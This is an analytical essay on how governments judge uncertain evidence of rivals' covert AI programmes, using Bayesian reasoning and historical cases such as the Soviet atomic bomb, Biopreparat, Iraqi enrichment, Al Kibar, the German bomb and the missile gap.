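# Uncertainty about rivals' secret programmes in the analysis of AI races

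## What is uncertain about a rival's secret programme, and why does it matter?

A secret programme is a weapons or technology effort whose existence, size or progress a state conceals from its rivals. States ran secret nuclear, missile and biological programmes in the twentieth century, and foreign intelligence services misjudged some of them. International security analysts now face the same problem with artificial intelligence. They worry about covert AI projects, which are secret programmes to develop advanced AI outside any declared or publicly known facility.

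A government's intelligence services might watch a rival for a year without finding a secret AI project. Satellites show no unexplained data centre, no informant reports a secret laboratory, and the rival's companies publish about what anyone would expect. This could mean that no project exists or that the rival hides things well. The government has to choose whether to speed up its own AI work before it knows which is true.

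### Four unknowns

The government in this position does not know:

- whether a programme exists;
- how large it is, in chips, electricity and researchers;
- how far it has got;
- whether success would be decisive.

An answer to one of these questions may leave the others open. Knowing the size of a rival's programme, for instance, does not establish how far it has progressed. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, points out that new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to develop AI, so hardware is a weak guide to capability. A rival may also have stolen results that it could not have produced itself. To show how long intrusions can go unnoticed, Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023.

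A decisive capability is one that would let its owner impose its will on rivals before they could respond. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about whether AI could provide one. One contributor, Karl Mueller, lists four hypothetical forms that advocates of the idea have proposed: military and cyber power that no other state can resist, defences that stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. Another, James Fearon, doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks, while the attacker can never rehearse the real attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are also sceptical, because the owner would have to reduce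 the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

Spies cannot settle this dispute, because the rival's own scientists do not know the answer either. It still affects policy. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do, so belief in a capability could start a war even if the capability turns out to be impossible. Patell and Guest add that a state may believe its rival could gain overwhelming power and still be unsure whether the rival would use it.

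A race here is a competition in which each state speeds up its own programme because it thinks another may reach a decisive capability first. Writers on AI use the word in several senses, and in the volume by Kreps and colleagues the editors did not impose a single definition. Under the definition used here, a state can race against a programme that does not exist, because it only has to believe that a rival may get there first.

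### Misses, false alarms and the security dilemma

A government can underestimate a rival's secret programme (a miss) or overestimate it (a false alarm). Either error can be about whether the programme exists or how large it is.

A state that misses a rival's programme may lose its independence if the capability is decisive; otherwise it has fallen behind and can try to catch up. A false alarm costs money and pushes the state to take risks with its own technology. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 volume, notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if competitors do so. At worst, a false alarm leads to a preventive attack on a country that had no such programme.

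Suppose a government considers missing a real programme thirty times as bad as acting on a false alarm, and suppose that acting in time would avert the harm from a miss. Acting is then the better choice whenever the probability of a programme exceeds 1 in 31, or about 3%, so the government will act on some suspicions that it thinks are probably wrong.

When a state acts to protect itself from a rival, it can alarm that rival. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe, whatever the first state intends. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony. In a recent parallel, a commission of the US Congress recommended in 2024 that the country pursue human-level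 general AI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the recommendation in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The commission's report gives Chinese planners a reason to start racing.

Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited, of holding back while the other side does not, drives the security dilemma most strongly. States that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.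 The two camps could have agreed on every fact about the Soviet programme and still disagreed about what to do. Likewise, the more decisive a government expects AI to be, the less evidence it will wait for before acting. In the extreme case, known as first-strike instability, each side gains by attacking first, so a state that fears an attack has a reason to launch one itself.

A state that responds quickly and severely to every increase in a rival's arms has to pay for the weapons, but Jervis thought it loses more by giving up cooperation and raising the danger of needless arms races and wars. Still, he did not think suspicion was always a mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, and their policy helped to destroy Europe.

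### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick wrote it as R = P × L, where P is the odds in favour of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives and R is the odds afterwards. L, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if it is false. If L is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

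In a hypothetical case, a government initially sees a 5% chance that its rival has a covert AI project. If the project exists, there is an 80% chance that some warning sign will appear within the year, such as a defector or an odd pattern of chip purchases. If it doesn't, there is still a 10% chance of a sign that looks the same.

In 1,000 such cases, the project would exist in 50, and 40 of those would produce a warning. Another 95 warnings would come from the 950 cases with no project. Only 40 of the 135 warnings would be genuine, so a warning raises the probability of a project from 5% to about 30%. That is a serious reason to look harder, even though the warning is more than twice as likely to be false as true. The remaining 865 cases would produce no warning, and only 10 of them would contain a project, so the absence of a warning lowers the probability to about 1%.

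Seeing no sign of a project is reassuring almost entirely because we assume a real one would have an 80% chance of producing a sign. If the rival conceals its work so well that this chance is only 15%, seeing no sign leaves the probability of a project at 4.7%, barely below where it started.

| Chance of a sign if the project exists | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
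| 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 21% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 7% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In every row, the starting belief is 5% and the chance of a false sign is 10%. A government with a 3% threshold for action would stand down in the first row and act in the third, even though the year was equally uneventful in both.

In practice the government will not know which row it is in. If it gives even odds to good concealment (15%) and poor concealment (80%), silence leaves the probability of a project at about 3%, and roughly four-fifths of that is the probability of a well-hidden one. A quiet year therefore makes a project less likely, but makes any project that does exist more likely to be well concealed. Where a real programme is more likely than an innocent rival to produce signs, silence can only lower the probability of a programme, though it may lower it by very little. *Absence of Evidence Is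 Evidence of Absence* illustrates the easy mistake of treating silence as proof of concealment with an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 the California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". His inference would be sound only if quiet were more likely from a group with saboteurs than from a group without them.

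Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes how CIA analysts tested the method in 1967 on the evidence available in 1962 about whether the Soviet Union would send strategic missiles to Cuba. They started with odds of ten to one against, partly because aerial photographs had failed to confirm more than 200 earlier reports of missiles on the island. The evidence brought the odds to three to one against by mid-September 1962 and to even by the end of the first week of October. The analysts already knew the outcome when they weighed each item, so the result is weak evidence that the method would have worked at the time.

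Zlotnick drew a more useful lesson from the exercise. The intelligence collected on Cuba was massive, but it covered few separate subjects, and with so few independent items, the starting odds largely determined the final ones. A covert AI project would pose the same problem. Suppose one analyst initially puts the probability of such a project at 5% and a colleague puts it at 20%. If a project would be well concealed, a year without signs of one lowers their estimates only to 4.7% and 19%. They will still disagree, mostly because they started with different estimates.

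People also give evidence less weight than the rule requires. In University of Michigan experiments that Zlotnick reports, students judged how strongly a series of events pointed to war. When their judgements implied odds of 19 to 1 for war, they typically settled on 2 to 1. When their judgements implied 19 to 1 for peace, they settled on about 6 to 1, which is a 14% chance of war instead of 5%. If governments behave as the students did, they will respond too weakly to real warnings and stay too suspicious after real reassurance. A government can also change its policy, so finding no sign of a programme last year is weaker evidence that none exists this year.

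### Why AI programmes are harder to read than missiles

Analysts can count missiles, silos and bombers, but AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise even when the tester has full access. Two sides may therefore look at the same facts and disagree about who is ahead. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the 2025 volume, attributes the difficulty to the fact that progress happens in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. A developer can copy code, hide it or disclose only part of it. In Bayes' rule, all this lowers the probability of a sign appearing if the project is real.

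Companies already keep their best models to themselves for a time. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that in late 2026 both companies still held models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a research version of the company's model Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years, and that some people inside the companies wanted to keep future models internal permanently.

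The public products of a rival's laboratories show a foreign government only the minimum those laboratories can do. The gap between public products and internal capabilities may grow. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, namely the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that Anthropic published test results for its Mythos model, including a marked jump in cyber capability, before releasing it. A state that runs a secret project can suppress most of these pressures.

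A rival may not distinguish an unreleased commercial model in a known data centre from a covert AI project. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Civilian and military AI also run on the same chips and often on the same models. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect commercial breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because firms profit from publicity. But they warn that a state could use commercial work to cover military work. A large order of chips is then about as likely from a rival that wants better chatbots as from one that wants weapons, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Innocent activity that looks suspicious raises the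 rate of false signs. If that rate rose from 10% to 40% in the earlier example, a warning would raise the probability from 5% to only about 10%.

A government's own research also used to be a fair guide to what its rivals might be doing, because scientists on both sides worked from the same physics and mathematics at a similar human pace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that this may no longer hold, because no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents working together on a supercomputer might find. The paper proposes that a state run such searches itself, at scale, but a rival could easily interpret that as racing.

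These difficulties can also lead observers to overestimate a rival. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI progress. It recommends that intelligence services track data centres' electricity use, smuggled chips and the whereabouts of leading researchers, all of which are harder to hide than code. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cautions that some dangerous military uses of AI may not need a conspicuous facility. Training the most capable models does need one, along with a great many chips, and those chips give outsiders a way to estimate how large a secret project could be.

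## Which secret weapons programmes did intelligence services miss or find late?

In the 1940s, American officials tried to judge the Soviet atomic bomb programme by its scarcest input, uranium. Analysts of AI now propose to judge hidden AI programmes by their chips in much the same way. This kind of reasoning, called a bounding argument, sets an upper limit on what a hidden programme could achieve from the inputs it could have obtained. The officials were right that uranium was the bottleneck, but their best guess at the date of the first Soviet bomb was almost four years too late.

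Foreign intelligence services later misjudged the Soviet biological weapons programme, Iraq's secret uranium enrichment work, and a reactor Syria built in its eastern desert. They had some evidence of all four programmes well before they understood it.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

After 1945 the United States assumed that Stalin wanted a bomb but did not know how far his scientists had got. In October 1946 American analysts expected a first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their regular reviews of the question mainly gave more weight to 1953, as Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The following July, the CIA's *Status of the U.S.S.R. Atomic Energy Project* (1949), prepared by a committee from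 several departments, kept mid-1953 as the most probable date.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that on 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts were still giving 1953 as the date for the first Soviet bomb. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months, but he was counting from mid-1950, which his agency had called a remotely possible date.

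In late 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, made three forecasts of how long the Soviets would take to build an atomic bomb. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he predicted about ten years in September, five to twenty in October, and fifteen to twenty in November if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz published an estimate of five years in 1946. Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer delay and were further from the truth.

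The United States and Britain had been secretly buying up the world's uranium through a body called the Combined Development Trust. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a letter to the head of the committee that oversaw the trust, Groves (1945) reported that the trust's member states controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium. He assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. He wrote that Soviet deposits were far inferior and probably unusable unless the Soviet government "completely disregarded" the cost.

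### Why the uranium limit failed

Stalin did disregard the cost. In *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Medvedev describes how donkeys carried ore from Central Asian mines along mountain paths, at most 100 kilograms at a time. At the end of 1944 the Soviet uranium industry had only 500 workers. Stalin then handed it to the secret police, who staffed it with prisoners and deportees. Its plants processed 10,000 tons of ore in 1945 and 176,000 tons in 1947. In 1947 it took about 7,000 tons of ore to produce one ton of uranium metal.

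Even with forced labour, the Central Asian mines did not produce enough uranium for the first two Soviet reactors, which needed 46 and 150 tons. At the 1947 rate of about 25 tons of metal a year, supplying both would have taken nearly eight years. Output doubled in 1948, but Groves was broadly right that relying on Soviet ore alone would have meant a long delay.

The Soviet Union had other sources of uranium. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) describes how Soviet physicists searched occupied Germany for it in 1945. Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned that a large stock was in a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and in the last one they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery. The search teams sent home about 300 tons of uranium compounds, enough to start both reactors. Igor Kurchatov,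 the programme's scientific director, believed that this uranium saved a year. The Red Army also occupied the Jáchymov mines in Czechoslovakia, which the Historical Association describes as the one known source outside the Western Allies' reach.

A stolen bomb design helped the Soviet Union overcome its shortage of uranium ore. Low-grade ore was adequate for breeding plutonium in a reactor, whereas separating enough uranium-235 for a simpler type of bomb would have been slower and more expensive. A plutonium bomb needs a difficult design in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. Two spies in the Manhattan Project each supplied that design, and Soviet scientists copied it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that the West's failure to protect the design made its control of the ore less effective. It suggests that restricting access to AI hardware and protecting AI research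 secrets could likewise reinforce each other.

### The calcium evidence

American analysts had little direct information about any of this. They had no agents inside the Soviet Union, according to Gordin, and the programme's managers worked hard to hide it. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a letter in which Kurchatov asked to move the first plutonium plant to a lakeside site, because he feared that steam from the cooling towers needed at the original site would reveal the plant. Outsiders learned more from a supplier in occupied Germany.

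In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the factory had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. Very pure calcium can be used to turn uranium compounds into metal. In *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt describes how he and his fellow analysts followed up the report. The Soviets had ordered 30 tons a month, while American firms made three to five tons a year for all non-nuclear purposes. German industry had no ordinary use for so much calcium of that purity. A laboratory in Iowa tested samples and found them good enough for nuclear work. Shipping papers showed three rail cars of calcium leaving for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where captured German specialists were making uranium metal.

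By Steury's account, that much calcium implied up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts concluded that the Soviets appeared to be building two large plutonium reactors, but they set the conclusion aside because they believed the Soviets had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and another 2,200 tons in reserves. The reserve figure came from prewar geological surveys, and by 1947 Soviet miners were working deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of. Lowenhaupt later blamed "hubris", saying nobody had considered that the Soviets might know what they were doing and that the estimate of their uranium might be too low.

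The analysts' figures did not rule out an early bomb. The 514 tons of oxide would have contained over 400 tons of uranium, about twice what the first two reactors needed. A shortage of reserves could limit a later arsenal, but there was already enough uranium for a first weapon. In 1948 the CIA concluded that it had underestimated the reserves. It raised its forecast of how many bombs the Soviets could build but did not change its predicted date for the first one.

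The June 1947 report also gave a worst case, which was much closer to the truth. It assumed that the Soviets had just reached the stage the Americans reached in December 1942, when their first reactor started up, and would match the American pace from there. The United States had tested a bomb 31 months after its reactor started, so the earliest date for a Soviet test would be January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had actually started up on 25 December 1946. Adding 31 months to that date gives late July 1949, about a month before the actual test. Steury faults the analysts for relying on American experience, but the American pace was a good guide here. Their estimate was wrong because they did not know when the Soviet reactor had started. The close match was partly luck, since stolen designs sped up the Soviet programme while a uranium shortage slowed it down.

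### How the Soviet test came to light

In 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then the army's chief of staff, ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests. According to a CIA history, early intelligence on the Soviet project encouraged the air force to begin its watch two years before it expected a test. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive particles in its filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

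The new alert was real, though the history of false alerts made that unlikely. Burr reports that on 9 September Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious account that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first hypothesis. Further flights, rainwater samples and independent laboratory work then showed that the debris came from a recent plutonium explosion. That mixture of isotopes does not occur naturally, so a few good samples were enough to correct estimates that had been wrong for three years.

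Soviet leaders had kept quiet about the test to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. Truman's announcement had the effect they feared, helping to prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 policy paper that called for a massive increase in American military spending.

### Biopreparat

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them but does not provide for inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that was nominally a civilian drug and vaccine business. Ken Alibek, its former first deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it came to employ more than 30,000 people. Biopreparat developed weapons from anthrax,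 plague, smallpox and other diseases, while the Ministry of Defence ran its own laboratories.

One of those military laboratories caused the first serious public suspicion. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military compound in the city, and Washington raised the matter publicly in 1980. People do catch anthrax from infected livestock, and Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading opponent of biological weapons, considered the Soviet explanation plausible through most of the 1980s.

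President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that year to interview victims' families and map where the victims had been. He and his colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. Livestock had died further along the same line, a pattern that contaminated meat would not have produced.

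The United States formally accused the Soviet Union during the 1980s of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Western governments did not know how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was or that Biopreparat's civilian institutes belonged to it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of those institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the network. By then Biopreparat had operated for about fifteen years.

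British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, but their hosts denied any weapons work. Alibek, who had helped prepare the sites for the visit, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the programme was larger than Pasechnik could have known.

Soviet officials were making the opposite mistake about the United States. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed Nixon's renunciation was a trick. He believed this until December 1991, when he joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted. By his account, Soviet military officials still wanted a report saying that an American programme existed. The United States may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, argued in the *Bulletin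 of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of continuing American biological work.

How much this fear mattered is uncertain. Alibek was recalling it years later, after he had changed sides, and it gave him and his colleagues a respectable motive for their work. The Soviet Union had also worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s prominent scientists were pressing the leadership to invest in genetic engineering. The belief in an American programme probably made it easier to expand work that already had strong supporters. If so, that mistaken belief contributed to a Soviet programme whose size the West then missed.

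No one has shown that Biopreparat gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage. A secret weapon cannot deter an enemy who does not know about it, and the Soviet Union could not threaten to use this one without admitting that it had broken a treaty. Biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and an American president could have answered a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), could establish little about how Soviet commanders would have used their arsenal. The arsenal might still have killed enormous numbers of people in an all-out war, but the peacetime record cannot show how much that would have changed the outcome.

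### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks compliance, regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear materials at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported no breach. After Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government secretly began trying to enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235 to the level needed for a bomb.

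Iraq's programme mainly used large electromagnets to separate the two kinds of uranium. The Manhattan Project had used the same method, which the United States abandoned after the war because it consumed so much electricity and labour. Much of the technical literature was public. Foreign analysts paid more attention to gas centrifuges, which are far more efficient and which Iraq was also pursuing. They did not expect a modern state to choose a process as wasteful as electromagnetic separation. American officials had made a similar mistake when they dismissed Soviet ore as too expensive to mine.

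Western governments knew that Iraq wanted a bomb, but they badly underestimated what it had built. The warnings included the seizure in London in March 1990 of electrical parts suitable for a nuclear trigger. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) reports that inspectors later found more than twenty. Iraq had produced only small amounts of enriched uranium by the time of the war. Later estimates of how much longer it needed to build a bomb vary widely, but one to three years is a common range.

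Iraq's defeat made it possible to discover its secret enrichment work, because the ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. In the spring of 1991, an Iraqi defector described the electromagnetic enrichment equipment. Particles on the clothes of foreigners whom Iraq had held hostage at Tuwaitha pointed to the same process. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying large magnets out of a military base while Iraqi guards fired shots into the air. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July, about nine years after it began.

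In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, defected to Jordan. Iraq's government then disclosed that after invading Kuwait in 1990 it had started a crash effort to make one bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Four years of unusually intrusive inspection had not uncovered that plan. These surprises made American analysts readier to believe in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons again, when it was not.

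### Al Kibar

Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, in about 2001, with help from North Korea. The builders hid its distinctive shape behind extra walls and a false roof, and ran the cooling pipes underground to the river. They put no conspicuous air defences around it. American analysts noticed the building in satellite pictures around 2005 but could not work out what it was for.

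Israeli intelligence solved the problem in the spring of 2007, when it obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official who was visiting Vienna. They showed the reactor vessel under construction and the top of the core, which closely resembled that of North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. American officials judged that the reactor was close to operation. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September 2007.

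In April 2008, American intelligence officials told reporters that photographs gave them high confidence that the building was a reactor. They also had high confidence that North Korea had helped to build it, but only low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. Even so, most of them thought a weapon was the only sensible explanation, since the site had no power lines and was poorly suited to research.

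Syria levelled the site and put up another building before it let IAEA inspectors visit in June 2008. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

### What exposed the four programmes

| Programme | Time concealed or misjudged | What outsiders got wrong | Earlier clue | What settled it |
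|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | About 3 years | How far it had got | Calcium shipments | Radioactive particles |
| Biopreparat | About 15 years | Its size, and the role of civilian institutes | Anthrax outbreak | Defectors |
| Iraqi enrichment | About 9 years | Its size and main method | Purchases abroad | A defector and inspectors |
| Al Kibar | About 6 years | What the building was | Satellite images | Photographs from inside |

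Insiders, or material taken from them, were crucial in three of the four cases. Satellite images showed the building at Al Kibar, but analysts could not tell from them what it was. Inspectors in Iraq achieved little while they could visit only declared sites, but they achieved a great deal once they could follow up a defector's report with surprise visits. However, defections are hard to plan for. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior employee defected to the West.

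Radioactive particles gave the clearest evidence of the Soviet bomb programme, but only because the Soviets had exploded a bomb in the open air, and by then the programme had succeeded. Outsiders might detect a covert AI project's building or its electricity use, but a successful training run releases nothing like fallout from which they could learn what the new model can do.

In 1946 and 1947 the analysts had strong evidence from Bitterfeld but discounted it because it conflicted with their uranium figures. Collecting more evidence would not have corrected that error unless they had also been willing to question the figures. The early evidence from Sverdlovsk was ambiguous, and settling the matter required interviews there.

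These cases cannot show how often intelligence services fail, because historians study famous failures more than routine successes. Gordin notes one such success, for example: the United States announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place in 1964. Failures are also undercounted, and this bias is harder to correct, because a programme that nobody has exposed does not appear in any history. Some programmes enter the record only when the governments that ran them disclose them. Foreign governments had suspected South Africa of nuclear weapons work since the 1970s, but it was President F. W. de Klerk who revealed in 1993 that the country had built six bombs and dismantled them.

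Concealment also looks shorter than it is because undiscovered programmes are missing from the record. Suppose that states start 100 secret programmes in the same year, and that outsiders have a 10% chance each year of exposing each programme that is still hidden. After ten years they will have found about 65, which will have stayed hidden for an average of 4.6 years. The true average for all 100 is ten years, because the other 35 will stay hidden for longer than any of those already found. A government that used only the known cases to estimate how long it would take to discover a rival's programme would expect to need less than half the time it would really need on average.

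## When did governments race or fight against programmes that did not exist?

Governments have also overestimated rivals' programmes. The United States began building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany never made a serious attempt. In 1960 American intelligence agencies expected that within about a year the Soviet Union would have well over a hundred intercontinental missiles ready to fire, but it turned out to have four launchers. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq had given up years before. All three fears had some basis. Germany had a small uranium project, the Soviet Union was testing missiles, and Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before 1991.

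### The German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Many of the physicists who then urged the British and American governments to act had fled Hitler and knew how able their former colleagues were. Some thought Germany might be two years ahead, according to the Nuclear Museum.

Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, finds that American scientists' fears of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June of that year Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they would probably be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, so he assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. His warning also supported his request for a faster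 American programme.

German scientists knew about the same possibilities, but they judged a bomb to be harder and riskier than the Americans did. In 1942 they expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and German industry was short of materials and labour. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay that warns AI researchers about mistaken races, gives these as reasons why Germany did not attempt a Manhattan Project. German physicists continued small-scale work on reactors and assumed that nobody else would succeed in building a bomb. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) quotes the secretly recorded conversations of captured German physicists on the day of Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first suggested that some American amateur was bluffing.

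By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was not making progress towards a bomb. The British had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily account for Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the huge factories that a bomb would require. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, did not accept this conclusion as final. He replied in January 1944 that Germany reportedly had enough raw material, that its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem, and that both facts "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard a German bomb. Another year without signs of a German bomb project could not have met that standard, because Germany would still have had the uranium and the scientists.

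Groves also sent a team of scientists and intelligence officers, the Alsos mission, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers at the University of Strasbourg that included letters from Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon. Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until the Allies seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

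The American project continued anyway. Its leaders had begun describing its purpose differently before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

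Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, recalls in *Rotblat Account* his shock in March 1944 when Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. He stayed because he thought the Germans might still find a shortcut to a bomb. When it became clear late in 1944 that they had abandoned their effort, he asked to go home, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Security officers told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving.

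No other scientist is known to have left on those grounds. Rotblat wrote that the reason colleagues most often gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and others feared for their careers. He was recalling these conversations forty years later, but his own departure shows that a scientist could leave because of the news about Germany.

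Belfield suggests that fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess, since the United States might have built the bomb during the Cold War for other reasons. It is much clearer that the American project sped up the Soviet one, because Soviet spies stole the American design.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. It launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). American bombers stood at unprotected bases, and a few hundred missiles might have destroyed most of them before they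 took off.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter (1975) report in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, that analysts accepted this as fact. Yet the Soviets were testing their missile less often than a crash programme would have required. An American panel of missile experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights by July 1959 and learned in August that there had been only 15. The agencies stopped describing the effort as a crash programme, but their next forecast, in February 1960, was still far too high.

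| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

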